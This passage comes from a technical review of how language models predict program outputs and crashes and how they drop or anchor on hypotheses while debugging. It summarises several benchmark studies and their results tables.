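The researchers give several reasons for the remaining failures. Some models did not use the supplied value correctly in their later reasoning. Other traces had errors that a correct value could not fix, such as a misunderstood loop or branch. Some models made new mistakes after receiving the right value. The paper does not report how common each problem was.

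The list of factorials shows why giving Claude one correct value may not be enough. Claude went wrong after position 28, so the first value it needed was the factorial of 30. Even with that number, it would still have had to calculate the factorial of 32, which is just as hard.

Models also fail to use correct information in other kinds of tasks. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, gave models up to ten attempts at questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. After each wrong answer, another model that knew the solution explained what had gone wrong without revealing the answer. The models improved, but not as much as they would have if they had used all the feedback. For the strongest model, Claude 3.7 with extended thinking, most of the remaining errors occurred even though the feedback was clear and accurate.

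Multiplication tests suggest that models find feedback harder to use when the rules are unfamiliar. With feedback, the two Claude models became almost perfect at multiplying ordinary five-digit numbers. No model got above 20% when the task used the rules of hexadecimal arithmetic, which has sixteen digits instead of ten. Some of the feedback on that task was poor, but this did not fully explain the low scores. A model that has misunderstood an unusual rule of a programming language might be similarly hard to correct.

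The 58% figure does not measure how well models correct themselves, because people had already found the first wrong step, decided what the calculation should have been and written the code for it. A model working alone would first have to suspect the right step. Being told what is wrong can help a lot. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) tested models on improving flawed responses in general, not simulated runs. The larger model resolved 70% of the problems without being told about them and 89% when it received feedback, while the smaller model resolved 26% and 53%.

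The repair test also had no comparison group. Models often give a different answer when asked the same question again, so some of the 258 corrections might have happened without the supplied value. Asking again without it would have shown how many.

### How one slip removes the true cause

A miscount like Gemini's could ruin the diagnosis of `drop_zeros`. Suppose a model correctly hypothesizes that a zero before the last position triggers the failure, and tests this on [3, 8, 0, 6], but counts three elements instead of four. It then expects the loop to stop after `i` = 2.

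| i | Real run | Simulated run with the miscount |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | xs[0] is 3, so nothing changes | The same |
| 1 | xs[1] is 8, so nothing changes | The same |
| 2 | xs[2] is 0, and the function removes it, leaving [3, 8, 6] | The same |
| 3 | xs[3] does not exist, and Python raises IndexError | The loop has ended, and the function returns [3, 8, 6] |

The hypothesis predicted a crash and the simulated run doesn't crash, so the model rejects the true cause. Its reasoning after the miscount is sound, and [3, 8, 6] is what the function is supposed to return, so the result gives no reason to recheck the simulation.

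Few models would miscount a list of four, but a diagnosis usually depends on several simulated runs, any of which could go wrong. The earlier diagnosis of `drop_zeros` used three. If errors are independent, a model with the average accuracy that Abdollahi and colleagues measured on regular inputs would get all three outputs right 83% of the time. On edge cases, which are often the most useful inputs for telling hypotheses apart, the figure falls to 71%. Current models would do better on a function this short, and some wrong outputs would still lead to the right verdict. For example, a model that wrongly predicted [7, 4, 1] for the input [4, 7, 1] would still conclude correctly that a list without zeros does not crash.

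## Whether models foresee that a program will crash

Suppose a programmer asks a model what `drop_zeros([4, 0, 7])` returns. The function crashes before it returns a value, but the wording of the question implies that it returns one, and `[4, 7]` looks like a sensible answer. To answer correctly, the model has to simulate the function and then reject the question's premise.

Foreseeing a crash also takes a different kind of check from working out a value. Most operations work only under certain conditions. If a list has n elements, for example, Python can carry out `xs[i]` only when

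−n ≤ i < n

where negative positions count from the end of the list. A division needs a divisor other than zero, and a dictionary lookup needs a key that the dictionary contains. An interpreter tests these conditions at every step and raises an exception when one fails. Nothing forces a model to stop at the same point. It can write that `xs[2]` is not zero, although the list has only two elements, and carry on to a plausible result. The conditions hold in most runs of most programs, so a model that never checks them will usually still give the right answer.

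### New inputs for familiar functions

CRUXEval leaves out crashes, so it cannot reveal this weakness. To include them, Spiess and colleagues altered each function's original input in ways that suited the input's type and ran the function on the result. If the run finished normally, they recorded the output. If it raised an exception, they added the case to a separate collection of crashes. They stopped any run that lasted more than five seconds and counted it as a timeout.

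They tested 14 models, starting with the inputs that ran normally. For 684 of the functions, they had ten altered inputs as well as the original. The last column of the table counts a function only if the model predicted the output correctly for every input. Nemotron 14B had the highest scores of the 11 open-weight models.

| Model | Original inputs | Altered inputs | Functions with every input right |
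|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.10% | 99.36% | 97.16% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 96.78% | 96.61% | 82.75% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.12% | 79.61% | 56.14% |
| Nemotron 14B | 67.25% | 65.06% | 33.48% |

GPT-5.2's score fell by almost 20 points when the inputs changed, while the other models' scores in the table barely changed. Its errors were concentrated in certain functions. If they had been spread at random, it would have got all ten altered inputs right for only about 10% of the functions, but it did so for 56%. In the remaining functions, it got nearly half of the altered inputs wrong. Some functions were evidently too hard for it to simulate reliably, even though it had answered almost all of them correctly on the original input.

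Changing the code instead of the inputs had a similar effect. In one test, the researchers swapped operands and blocks, turned `for` loops into `while` loops, and inserted code that does nothing. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 99.24% to 76.40%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 99.24% to 95.79%. In another test, they replaced the variable names with common names from unrelated Python projects. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell to 75.75%, and Gemini 3 Pro's only to 98.37%.

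Orvalho and Kwiatkowska found the reverse when they renamed variables in LiveCodeBench programs. GPT-5.2 kept its score, while Gemini 3's fell by about a third. The contradiction suggests that how researchers query a model can matter as much as which model they use, since the models explained their answers in Orvalho and Kwiatkowska's study but Spiess and colleagues' prompt forbade any explanation.

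The researchers also examined whether runs with more branching are harder to predict. They counted a decision each time a loop started a new pass or the program tested part of a condition. By this count, `drop_zeros` makes six decisions on [4, 7, 1], two in each pass. Average accuracy across all 14 models fell from 58.5% on runs with at most one decision to 33.7% on runs with 28 or more. It recovered slightly between 6 and 15 decisions, and the overall association between decisions and accuracy was weak. Gemini 3 Pro was an exception, as its few errors tended to come on runs with fewer decisions.

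### Crashes without a warning

Spiess and colleagues gave the three proprietary models all 834 cases in the crash collection, using the standard CRUXEval prompt, which does not mention exceptions. GPT-5 Nano named the right exception in 71.95% of cases and GPT-5.2 in 14.77%. Gemini 3 Pro did so in 48.56%, although it had made almost no mistakes on inputs that ran normally.

When the models were wrong, they had almost always predicted no exception rather than the wrong one. Accepting any exception as correct raised the scores only to 73.16% for GPT-5 Nano and 50.72% for Gemini, and did not change GPT-5.2's.

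The wording of the prompt probably contributed. It gives the model an unfinished assertion, such as `assert f(17) == ??`, and tells it to replace the question marks with a literal (a value written out in code), "even if the function is incorrect or incomplete". It also tells the model not to add any extra information. Both worked examples return ordinary values. A model that predicted the crash would have had to break the instructions to report it.

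To test this, the researchers told the models to give the type and message of any exception the code raises. They also included an example in which a function tries to read position 4 of a three-element list and the correct answer is an IndexError. In a separate test, they told the models to analyse the type and value of every variable but did not mention exceptions. The table shows how often each model named the right exception.

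| Model | Standard prompt | Instruction about types | Instruction about exceptions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 71.95% | 73.50% | 88.49% | 89.93% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48.56% | 81.89% | 98.20% | 98.92% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14.77% | 15.59% | 80.58% | 81.30% |

With one added instruction and an example, GPT-5.2 predicted the right exception more than five times as often, and Gemini 3 Pro missed almost none. Both models could therefore recognise most of these crashes but did not report them when prompted for a value.

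This matters for diagnosis because a model often has to predict whether code will crash. When it invents the input [0, 5] to test a hypothesis about `drop_zeros`, it may predict either what the function returns or whether it crashes. These results suggest that the prediction about crashing is more likely to be correct.

### The cost of expecting crashes

A model could score perfectly on a collection of crashes by predicting a crash every time, so Spiess and colleagues also tested the combined instructions on inputs that run normally. The accuracy of GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed. GPT-5.2's accuracy on the original and altered inputs together fell from 81.38% to 76.00%.

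Some of this drop came from false alarms. In about 4% of the cases that GPT-5.2 had previously answered correctly, it now predicted an exception that did not occur. The researchers could not explain the rest of the new errors.

When crashes are rare, even a low rate of false alarms can make a large share of a model's warnings wrong. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 runs crash. With the combined instructions, GPT-5.2 predicted some exception for 91% of the crashing inputs, so it would flag about 46 of the 50. The 4% figure corresponds to false alarms on at least 3.3% of normal inputs, so it would also flag at least about 31 of the other 950. Around two in five of its warnings would then be wrong.

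### Which exceptions the models missed

With the standard prompt, the results varied greatly between types of exception. The table leaves out four types with ten cases or fewer.

| Failure | What causes it | Cases | GPT-5 Nano | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypeError | An operation does not suit the type of a value | 358 | 56.0% | 5.3% | 27.7% |
| ValueError | The type is suitable but the value is not | 152 | 81.6% | 15.1% | 75.7% |
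| IndexError | A position lies outside a sequence | 138 | 95.5% | 24.6% | 61.6% |
| AttributeError | A value lacks the method or property the code uses | 73 | 94.4% | 1.4% | 26.0% |
| KeyError | A dictionary lacks the requested key | 54 | 94.4% | 83.3% | 98.1% |
| Timeout | The program keeps running | 36 | 27.8% | 0% | 63.9% |

TypeErrors made up 43% of the collection and were hard for all three models. Spiess and colleagues point out that Python raises this exception for many problems, including calls with the wrong number of arguments and attempts to loop over something that is not a collection. Python's rules about types are also easy to mix up. The expression `"3" * 2` is valid and gives "33", but `"3" + 2` raises a TypeError. A model that misapplies these rules can easily predict "32" or 5 instead of the error.

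In all three models, the instruction about exceptions helped with TypeErrors much more than the instruction about types did, even though the researchers had hoped the type instruction would help with those errors in particular. For the two GPT models, the instruction about types helped more with ValueErrors.

KeyErrors were only 6% of the cases but accounted for more than a third of the crashes GPT-5.2 predicted correctly. The study does not explain why. Several cases can come from the same function, as the timeouts did, so a few easy functions may have raised that share.

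### Endless loops

The 36 timeouts came from 11 programs, and the researchers confirmed by hand that each contained an infinite loop. Python raises no exception for such a loop, so they accepted any response with the word "infinite".

Running a program cannot always show whether it will stop, since a run that has lasted five seconds might finish in the sixth. Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can answer this question, known as the halting problem, for every program. Models can still judge many programs correctly, especially when they reason first. Copet and colleagues tested this in *CWM* with C programs translated into Python. If a program could run forever, the model had to give an input that made it do so. With reasoning, CWM and Qwen3 both improved markedly and were right on about 94% of first attempts.

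In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (2026), frontier models were often good at predicting whether a program would stop. But when asked to describe an endless run in a form that a program could verify, listing the states and the steps between them, they frequently failed to produce a valid description.

### Why GPT-5.2 missed so many crashes

Spiess and colleagues suggest that the models followed the standard prompt too literally. The effect of the added instruction supports this. Gemini's results do too, since it named the right exception in half of the cases when the prompt asked for a value and in almost all of them when the prompt allowed for an exception.

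Literal obedience cannot explain everything, however, because the instruction about types raised Gemini's score by 33 points without mentioning exceptions. It may have led Gemini to notice crashes it would otherwise have overlooked. The change in wording could also have made the model more willing to depart from the requested format. The combined prompt that the researchers print omits the phrase about incorrect or incomplete functions, and this omission may have made it easier to report a crash.

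GPT-5.2 did much worse than Gemini on altered inputs that ran normally. Obedience doesn't explain this gap either, because the prompt suited those inputs. A likely reason is that GPT-5.2 did no reasoning before it answered. Spiess and colleagues used each company's default settings, on the grounds that developers often leave them unchanged, and OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* lists the model's default reasoning effort as "none". The guide recommends asking the model to outline its steps at that setting, but the CRUXEval prompt forbade extra output, so GPT-5.2 probably had to give each answer without working through the function at all.

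The other two models had a large advantage in their default reasoning settings. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* gives "high" as the default thinking level for Gemini 3 Pro, and OpenAI's guide gives "medium" as the default for GPT-5, the family that includes GPT-5 Nano. This would explain why GPT-5 Nano, a small, cheap model, beat OpenAI's flagship by 17 points on the altered inputs. Spiess and colleagues propose instead that OpenAI compressed GPT-5 Nano in a way that made it generalise better. They offer no direct evidence for this, and the difference in reasoning effort is a simpler explanation.

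Newer models can predict a program's output much more accurately when they reason. In *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning effort correctly predicted 93.0% of the outputs of shorter runs, compared with 46.2% with minimal effort. DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy fell from 91.5% to 19.2% when the researchers turned its reasoning off. The programs were much harder than CRUXEval's functions, but none of the questions involved a crash.

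If GPT-5.2 was not reasoning, its 99% on the original questions becomes suspicious. It may have seen CRUXEval during training. The benchmark appeared in January 2024, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.2* page puts the model's knowledge cutoff at the end of August 2025. Its scores fit this explanation well:

| What the researchers changed | GPT-5.2's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | about 99% |
| The inputs | 79.6% |
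| The structure of the code | 76.4% |
| The variable names | 75.8% |
| Only the instructions in the prompt | 76.2% |

The last row covers the original functions with their original inputs, but the prompt contains the instructions about types and exceptions. Spiess and colleagues discuss only the overall drop of 5 points, but the drop was 23 points on the original questions and less than 4 on the altered ones. False alarms are too rare to account for the larger drop. It looks as though GPT-5.2 had memorized many answers and could retrieve them only when the text matched what it had seen. Its real ability to simulate these functions without reasoning was probably closer to 76–80%.

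Familiarity with the benchmark explains GPT-5.2's near-perfect score on the original questions, and the lack of reasoning explains why it fell behind Gemini on the altered ones. The wording of the prompt explains most of its failure on crashes, because the added instruction raised its score to 81% without changing its reasoning effort. Familiarity may have made that failure worse, since the answer to every CRUXEval question is a value. Repeating the experiment with GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort would test these explanations directly.

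### Choosing from a list of exceptions

In an earlier benchmark, *THROWBENCH* (Prenner and Robbes, 2025), the prompt indicated that a program might crash. The benchmark contains 2,466 short programs submitted to programming contests in Python, Java, C# and Ruby. Most of them crash on the given input, with 37 types of exception in all, and about a tenth finish normally. The prompt included the program, the input and a list of possible exceptions for that language, and the model had to choose one or answer that there would be no exception.

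One of the Java programs divides one input number by another and prints "Yes" if the result is 1. On the input "-1 0", it divides by zero and throws an ArithmeticException. A Python program turns a string into a list of letters and later calls `islower()` on the list. This is a string method that lists don't have, so Python raises an AttributeError.

The score combines precision, the share of a model's predictions that are right, with recall, the share of the correct answers that it finds:

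F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Six open-weight models with 7 to 34 billion parameters scored between 19% and 38%, with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder doing best. The models recognised division by zero relatively well, with Qwen2.5-Coder scoring 70% in Python and 73% in C#. No model scored above 17% on Java's NullPointerException, which occurs when code tries to use a missing object. The missing object may come from a much earlier part of the program, whereas a zero in the input is often close to the division that uses it.

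The models also struggled to recognise programs that would finish normally. Their scores for "no exception" ranged from 9% to 31%, depending on the model and the language. A prompt that failed to mention crashes could not explain this weakness. However, all six models are old and did not write out their reasoning, and five of them ran in a compressed form. Prenner and Robbes suggested that step-by-step reasoning might improve the results.

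### Predicting crashes that do not happen

A programmer reviewing code often wants to know whether any input could make it crash. *CERBERUS* (Dhulipala, Rong and Nguyen, 2025) asked GPT-4o to list the exceptions that could occur in 100 complete Java programs. Only 32% of its predictions were correct, and it found 31% of the real exceptions. Asking it to supply an input that would trigger each exception lowered the share of correct predictions to 30%.

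One of their examples has a loop with this condition, where `n` is the length of an array called `as`:

```java
for (int i = 0; i < k && (k+i) < n; i++)
```

The loop reads `as[i]` and `as[k+i]`. GPT-4 warned that it could read outside the array and gave n = 5 and k = 6 as an example. But the loop never runs with those values, because `k+i` starts at 6, which is not less than 5. The model had identified a common mistake but had not checked whether the loop condition prevents it. Abdollahi and colleagues found similar invented failures in traces of runs with known inputs.

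Cerberus, a system built by Dhulipala and colleagues, reduces such mistakes by making the models work through particular inputs. GPT-3.5 proposes a test input, and GPT-4o predicts which lines would run and whether the program would crash. At first, the system looks for inputs that reach new lines or cause errors. Once the predicted coverage reaches 100% or stops rising, it looks only for errors. It never runs the program, so it also works on incomplete code.

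| Test | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with a simple prompt, complete Java | 32% | 31% |
| Cerberus, complete Java | 72% | 56% |
| Cerberus, incomplete Java | 58% | 41% |
| Cerberus, Python | 74% | 80% |

The Python result is probably less impressive than it looks, because half of the 100 programs had syntax errors or missing imports, which a model can often spot without simulating a run. It is also unclear how much each part of the system contributes. In a comparison with simpler versions, Cerberus's precision is 72% in the paper's table but 58% in the text. Versions with two models but no two-phase search reached 49% and 52%, so the benefit of that search could be large or small.

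Some of Cerberus's apparent false alarms may have been real faults that developers had missed. Dhulipala and colleagues tested it on code from the programming forum Stack Overflow, and it flagged 8 of 50 snippets labelled as sound. Snippets got this label if developers had used them in their own projects without adding code to handle exceptions. In another 100 snippets with the same label, Cerberus found 79 that could crash, and the researchers confirmed this by running them.

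Newer models still raise many false alarms when given code without an input. In *RXSynth*, Eslamloo and Roy (2026) collected 170 real Java methods that had caused runtime exceptions, along with the developers' repaired versions. They showed each method to a model on its own, named an exception and asked whether the method was defective.

| Model | Defective methods it flagged | Repaired methods it cleared | Overall accuracy |
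|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.6% | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.5% | 41.2% | 68.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91.2% | 15.9% | 53.5% |

These models made the opposite mistake from those that Spiess and colleagues tested. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro missed crashes when the prompt asked for a value, while GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged most of the repaired methods as well as the defective ones when the prompt named an exception. Both sets of errors fit what the prompt suggested, but the experiments differ in too many ways to attribute the difference to the wording alone.

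Crashes are hard to predict partly because the models lack information. For example, whether a method can receive an empty reference depends on the code that calls it, which the models could not see. CRANE-LLM supplied similar missing information by giving the model the actual values of the program's variables.

The models often could not tell whether a single version of a method was safe, but they did much better when they saw both versions and had to pick the defective one. Length is a strong clue in this task because repairs usually add code, and a rule that treats the longer version as the repaired one would be right about 85% of the time. But on the 36 pairs in which the repair did not make the method longer, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were still right more than 94% of the time.

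## Dropping a hypothesis too soon or keeping it too long

A crash report shows that something is wrong, but the model still has to work out why. In a long reasoning trace, it usually considers several hypotheses. It has to keep deciding whether to continue with the current one or try another, and it can switch too early or too late.

Suppose a model's first hypothesis about `drop_zeros` is the right one, that removing an element shortens the list while the loop is still running. If it then writes "Alternatively, the range may go one step too far" before tracing a single list, it is underthinking, which means leaving a promising line of thought before working it out. A model can also anchor, which means fixing on one early hypothesis without examining plausible alternatives. This would happen if it started with the off-by-one range and went straight to a repair without checking what else could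 raise an IndexError.

Fixing one of these failures can make the other worse. Suppose a model tests each hypothesis by simulating a run, and one test in ten gives the wrong result. If the model drops a hypothesis after a single failed test, it loses 10% of the true causes and keeps 10% of the false ones. If it runs two tests and drops a hypothesis only when both fail, it loses just 1% of the true causes but keeps 19% of the false ones, assuming the errors are independent. More accurate tests would reduce both errors.

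### Measuring what follows a good idea

In *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for underthinking in open reasoning models, mainly QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1. They tested the models on questions from mathematics competitions and from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. On average, wrong answers had 225% more tokens than right ones and 418% more switches between lines of thought.

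That doesn't show that switching causes errors, because the models also switched more on harder problems, which they get wrong more often. The researchers therefore had to find out whether the models had abandoned anything worth keeping.

First, the researchers had another language model find phrases such as "alternatively" in each response and decide which ones marked a real change of approach. They treated the text between two changes as one thought. Then they gave two other models the problem, a single thought and the correct answer, and had each rate its confidence that the thought could lead to that answer. A thought counted as correct if either model gave it the top score of 2.

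The underthinking score measures how much of each wrong answer came after the first correct thought:

ξ = (1/N) × Σ (1 − T̂_i / T_i)

Here N is the number of wrong answers, T_i is the length of wrong answer i in tokens, and T̂_i is the number of tokens up to the end of its first correct thought. In one example, QwQ-32B-Preview had to find the points that satisfy two equations. Its first thought recognised that both equations describe ellipses, which was a sound start, but it left this idea after 411 tokens. It went through 24 more thoughts and ended with a guess after 7,681 tokens. The score for this answer is

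1 − 411/7681 ≈ 0.946

so almost 95% of the response came after the model already had a workable approach.

A wrong answer that contains no correct thought counts as 0 in the underthinking score, so a model that never produced a correct thought would get a perfect score. This makes the score a poor way to rank models. DeepSeek-R1 was more accurate than QwQ-32B-Preview on all three sets of questions, but its underthinking score was worse on two of them.

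Wang and colleagues report that more than 70% of the wrong answers contained at least one correct thought, but errors by the judging models may inflate this figure. When they checked the judges on 90 thoughts with known outcomes, the judges marked about 18% of the wrong ones as correct. If such errors were independent, a response with six wrong thoughts would have a 70% chance of containing at least one marked correct by mistake, and the ellipse response had 25 thoughts. A judge that knows the answer may also be able to finish a line of thought that the original model could not.

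### Making models switch less often

A better test is to make a model persist and see whether it gets more answers right. Before a language model picks its next token, it gives every candidate a score called a logit. Wang and colleagues lowered the scores of words that announce a switch:

new score = old score − α, during the first β tokens of a thought

After β tokens, the model could switch as freely as before. The chosen values were α = 3 and β = 600. Subtracting 3 divides a word's odds by about 20, so a word with a 50% chance of coming next would fall to about 5%.

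With this penalty, QwQ-32B-Preview's accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 38.3% to 44.1%. It gained only 1.5 points on the science questions and 0.6 on the hardest problems from another mathematics benchmark. DeepSeek-R1 gained 1 point on AIME. These gains suggest that some abandoned thoughts were worth continuing. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell slightly when it was simply told to finish every idea. A strong penalty also worked less well when it lasted longer. With α = 20, accuracy on earlier AIME problems fell from 39.4% to 38.0% when the penalty covered 600 tokens instead of 300.

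A fixed penalty makes it harder to leave bad ideas as well as good ones. *SmartSwitch* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) aims to discourage only switches away from good ideas. Whenever a model writes a phrase like "alternatively", the system pauses it, and a second model, trained to score reasoning steps, rates how promising the abandoned thought was. The switch stands unless the score is above 0.7, in which case the system goes back to the point before the switch, adds a sentence urging the model to explore the idea further, and lets it continue.

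With SmartSwitch, QwQ-32B's accuracy rose from 79.5% to 86.7% on AIME 2024 and from 63.3% to 73.3% on AIME 2025. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, rose from 28.9% to 40.0% on the 2024 problems. Zhang and colleagues say their scores are averages over 32 responses per question. But all ten AIME scores with SmartSwitch correspond to a whole number of problems out of 30, which is very unlikely for such averages. The scores may come from single runs, in which one lucky answer adds 3.3 points. Some of the gain could also come from the second model's judgement of the mathematics rather than the original model's own.

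*SteadyThought* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to make this judgement itself. The researchers split the model's own traces into thoughts, using both switching phrases and points where its next-token prediction was unusually uncertain. They then had the model continue from the question and one thought alone, blocking words such as "wait" and "but" to keep it from changing course. If the continuation reached the right answer, they treated the thought as worth keeping and trained the model to prefer that continuation to what it had originally written after abandoning the thought.

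Peng and colleagues compared their method with Wang and colleagues' penalty and with a cruder one that makes words like "wait" almost impossible throughout the response. These are the accuracies on AIME 2024, averaged over eight runs:

| Model | Unchanged | "Wait" suppressed | Temporary penalty | SteadyThought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 27.5% | 22.1% | 30.4% | 30.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.1% | 55.8% | 58.3% | 64.6% |
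| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 60.4% | 49.2% | 62.5% | 64.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1% | 67.5% | 67.5% | 73.8% |

Suppressing "wait" lowered the accuracy of three of the four models by up to 11 points, which would make sense if models need such words to abandon a bad idea. SteadyThought improved the accuracy of all four. It also shortened responses by 19% to 35% on average across four benchmarks.

To test whether the trained models could still recover from a wrong start, Peng and colleagues collected responses whose first thought was wrong and had the models continue from that thought. Qwen3-8B reached the right answer in 26.6% of these cases after training, compared with 23.5% before, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model went from 13.2% to 20.3%. Training did not make the models worse at recovering, but even Qwen3-8B still failed about three times out of four. The rates are low partly because models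 tend to start badly on problems that are hard for them anyway.

### Why mathematics may be a poor guide

None of these three studies measured debugging. The closest test is in *SteadyThought*, which had models write new programs for 400 problems. Qwen3-8B solved 71.8% of them before the selective training and 83.2% afterwards, even though it trained only on math problems. It also reached 81.1% with the temporary penalty and 80.3% with "wait" suppressed, so the selective training had only a small advantage over these methods.

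In Maimon and colleagues' experiment with self-checked programs, about a third of the revisions that changed a program's outcome made it worse. This gives a rough idea of how often a model abandons something correct. However, the figure counts programs, and a model can drop and recover a hypothesis several times before it changes any code.

Wang and colleagues' score would be fairly easy to adapt. Researchers could take faults with known root causes, mark every hypothesis in a trace and note where the true cause first appears. They could then count how often the model later rejects the true cause, and record whether it ran a test first or just moved on. With the same annotations, they could measure how long the model keeps a false hypothesis after an observation has ruled it out.

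A penalty on switching that helps with algebra could easily do more harm than good when a model is comparing possible causes of a crash. A mathematics problem often has several routes to the same answer, so a model can pick any sound one and stay with it. A crash usually has one root cause, and a model that stays with a false explanation will not find it.

### Anchoring in cloud diagnosis

Anchoring has been studied more in a neighbouring field, the diagnosis of faults in large online services. These services consist of many small programs that call one another, and a fault in one can set off alerts in several others. In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models trace such alerts back to their source.

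For each fault, the model received alerts from three sources: error messages, unusual measurements such as high memory use, and slow or failed calls between services. It also had access to a map of how the components depend on one another. It had to propose three hypotheses, ranked by likelihood, each naming a faulty component, a type of fault and the path by which the trouble spread. The faults came from two test systems, 152 from MicroSS and 148 from Online Boutique, and each case had a single root cause.

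The researchers tested six open models with 3 to 104 billion parameters in three workflows. In the first, the model was given everything at once and answered in a single pass. In the second, called ReAct, it alternated between reasoning and looking things up with simple tools. In the third, plan-and-execute, it wrote a plan and then worked through it, making adjustments as results came in. A 70-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 could not use tools, so it was tested only in the first workflow. The experiment covered 48,000 simulated failure scenarios and took 228 days of computing time.

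Even the best model, Qwen 3 with 32 billion parameters, ranked the right component and fault type first in only 31% of the MicroSS cases and 3.5% of the Online Boutique cases. Random guessing would have been right in 2% and 0.1%. Letting the models investigate step by step did not reliably help them find the cause, and it made the smallest one much worse. Leaving out the alerts about calls between services often improved the diagnoses, apparently because these alerts were so numerous that they distracted the models from rarer, more useful signals.

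To find out what had gone wrong, Riddell and colleagues read samples of the models' reasoning and tool use, refining their list of failures over seven rounds. They ended with 16 kinds:

| Group | Kinds of failure |
|---|---|
| Procedure | Not revising a contradicted claim; treating imagined tool results as real; excessive speculation; repetition without progress; arithmetic mistakes |
| Knowledge of cloud systems | Misreading a measurement; blaming the component that reported the problem; blaming one copy of a service without specific evidence; choosing evidence arbitrarily |
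| General reasoning | Inventing evidence; getting the order of events wrong; claiming an unsupported cause; relying on weak evidence; anchoring; logical fallacies; self-contradiction |

GPT-5 then looked for these failures in 3,073 traces. Two of the researchers reviewed 30 of its annotated traces, and the study reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.92. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with a maximum of 1. Agreement was high, but 30 traces is a small sample for 16 kinds of failure, some of them rare.

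A model is anchoring when it "fixates prematurely on one hypothesis and neglects exploration of alternatives". GPT-5 was told to mark anchoring if the model considered fewer than two reasonable alternatives, or if it planned to explore several and had no good reason for not following through. For example, a model might decide to check which machines host three services, then look up the first and forget the other two. The definition distinguishes anchoring from failure to revise, in which a model keeps a claim after later evidence has contradicted it. An anchored model may never find contrary evidence, because it does not look for it.

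The table shows how often GPT-5 found anchoring and four other failures:

| Failure | Single pass | ReAct | Plan-and-execute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 3.5% | 23.8% | 18.0% |
| Not revising a contradicted claim | 0.1% | 4.7% | 12.7% |
| Repetition without progress | 0% | 25.3% | 25.9% |
| Choosing evidence arbitrarily | 27.9% | 36.2% | 34.3% |
| Relying on weak evidence | 85.3% | 85.1% | 69.8% |

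The one-pass figures are not good evidence that models anchor less when they answer in one pass, because GPT-5 was told to consider anchoring only if the model had an opportunity to explore. A model that answers immediately may have no such opportunity, and may receive no later evidence that it could ignore. The ReAct and plan-and-execute figures are more informative, with anchoring in about one trace in five. Weak evidence was by far the most common problem.

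### Failures that went with wrong diagnoses

Riddell and colleagues compared how often diagnoses were correct with and without each failure. If p₁ is the share of correct diagnoses when the failure is present and p₀ the share when it is absent, then

risk difference = p₁ − p₀ and relative risk = p₁ / p₀

For example, if 15% of anchored diagnoses and 35% of the others were correct, the risk difference would be −0.20 and the relative risk about 0.43. Four failures stood out: anchoring, repetition without progress, choosing evidence arbitrarily, and not revising a contradicted claim. When any one of these was present, the share of correct diagnoses was at least 15 percentage points lower, and at least 45% lower in relative terms.

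Two of these four are ways of keeping a hypothesis too long, which suggests that doing so hurts accuracy. But the figures don't prove that anchoring caused the wrong diagnoses. Llama 3.2, the smallest model, was among those that anchored most and was the least accurate, so anchoring may partly be a sign of a weak model. GPT-5 also had the correct diagnosis as context when it marked failures. Its instructions told it not to mark a failure merely because the diagnosis was wrong, but knowing the answer could still have led it to treat a narrow search as a mistake when the diagnosis was wrong and as efficient when it was right.

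Some failures were even associated with better diagnoses. With ReAct, a model's diagnosis was about 1.5 times as likely to be correct when the model speculated at length. With plan-and-execute, speculation was associated with far fewer correct diagnoses, but about 80% of the traces containing it also ended in a technical error, such as reaching the step limit.

### What carries over to crashing programs

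The rates in the table come from cloud incidents, which a model diagnoses from alerts without simulating any code. A model tracing `drop_zeros` has no alerts to sort through but can misread `range`, so the rates are weak evidence about how often a model would anchor on an off-by-one error.

In both tasks, after gathering evidence, the model has to decide what else could explain the observations and which observations would tell the explanations apart. Blaming the component that reports a problem is also much like blaming the line that Python names in its error message. The length check in `drop_zeros` is an example of the latter.

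Debugging should be easier in one respect than the tasks in Riddell and colleagues' study, because a programmer can create and run an input that separates two hypotheses, while the study's tools only let a model look up existing information. An anchored model gets little from this advantage because it has only one hypothesis. It will tend to choose inputs that should crash if that hypothesis is correct, such as [0, 5] for the off-by-one explanation of `drop_zeros`. The resulting crash looks like confirmation, but the true explanation predicts it too. A list without zeros would expose the mistake, but the model has no reason to try one unless it has a rival explanation that involves zeros.

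Most of the models in the study are also small or old. The Qwen 3 models, which write out long reasoning, anchored less than Llama 3.2 and Command R+. Current frontier models may anchor even less.

### Suspecting a flaw and answering anyway

Sometimes a model reaches the right conclusion early and then does not act on it. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested models on unanswerable mathematics questions, most of which were made by deleting a necessary fact. One question, for instance, asks how many metres James runs in a week but doesn't give the length of each sprint. The right response is to point out what is missing.

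GPT-4o read the models' traces step by step and marked where they first doubted that the question had an answer. The table shows the results for 582 altered school mathematics questions:

| Model | Suspected a flaw | Average step of first suspicion | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 2.0 | 16.5% |
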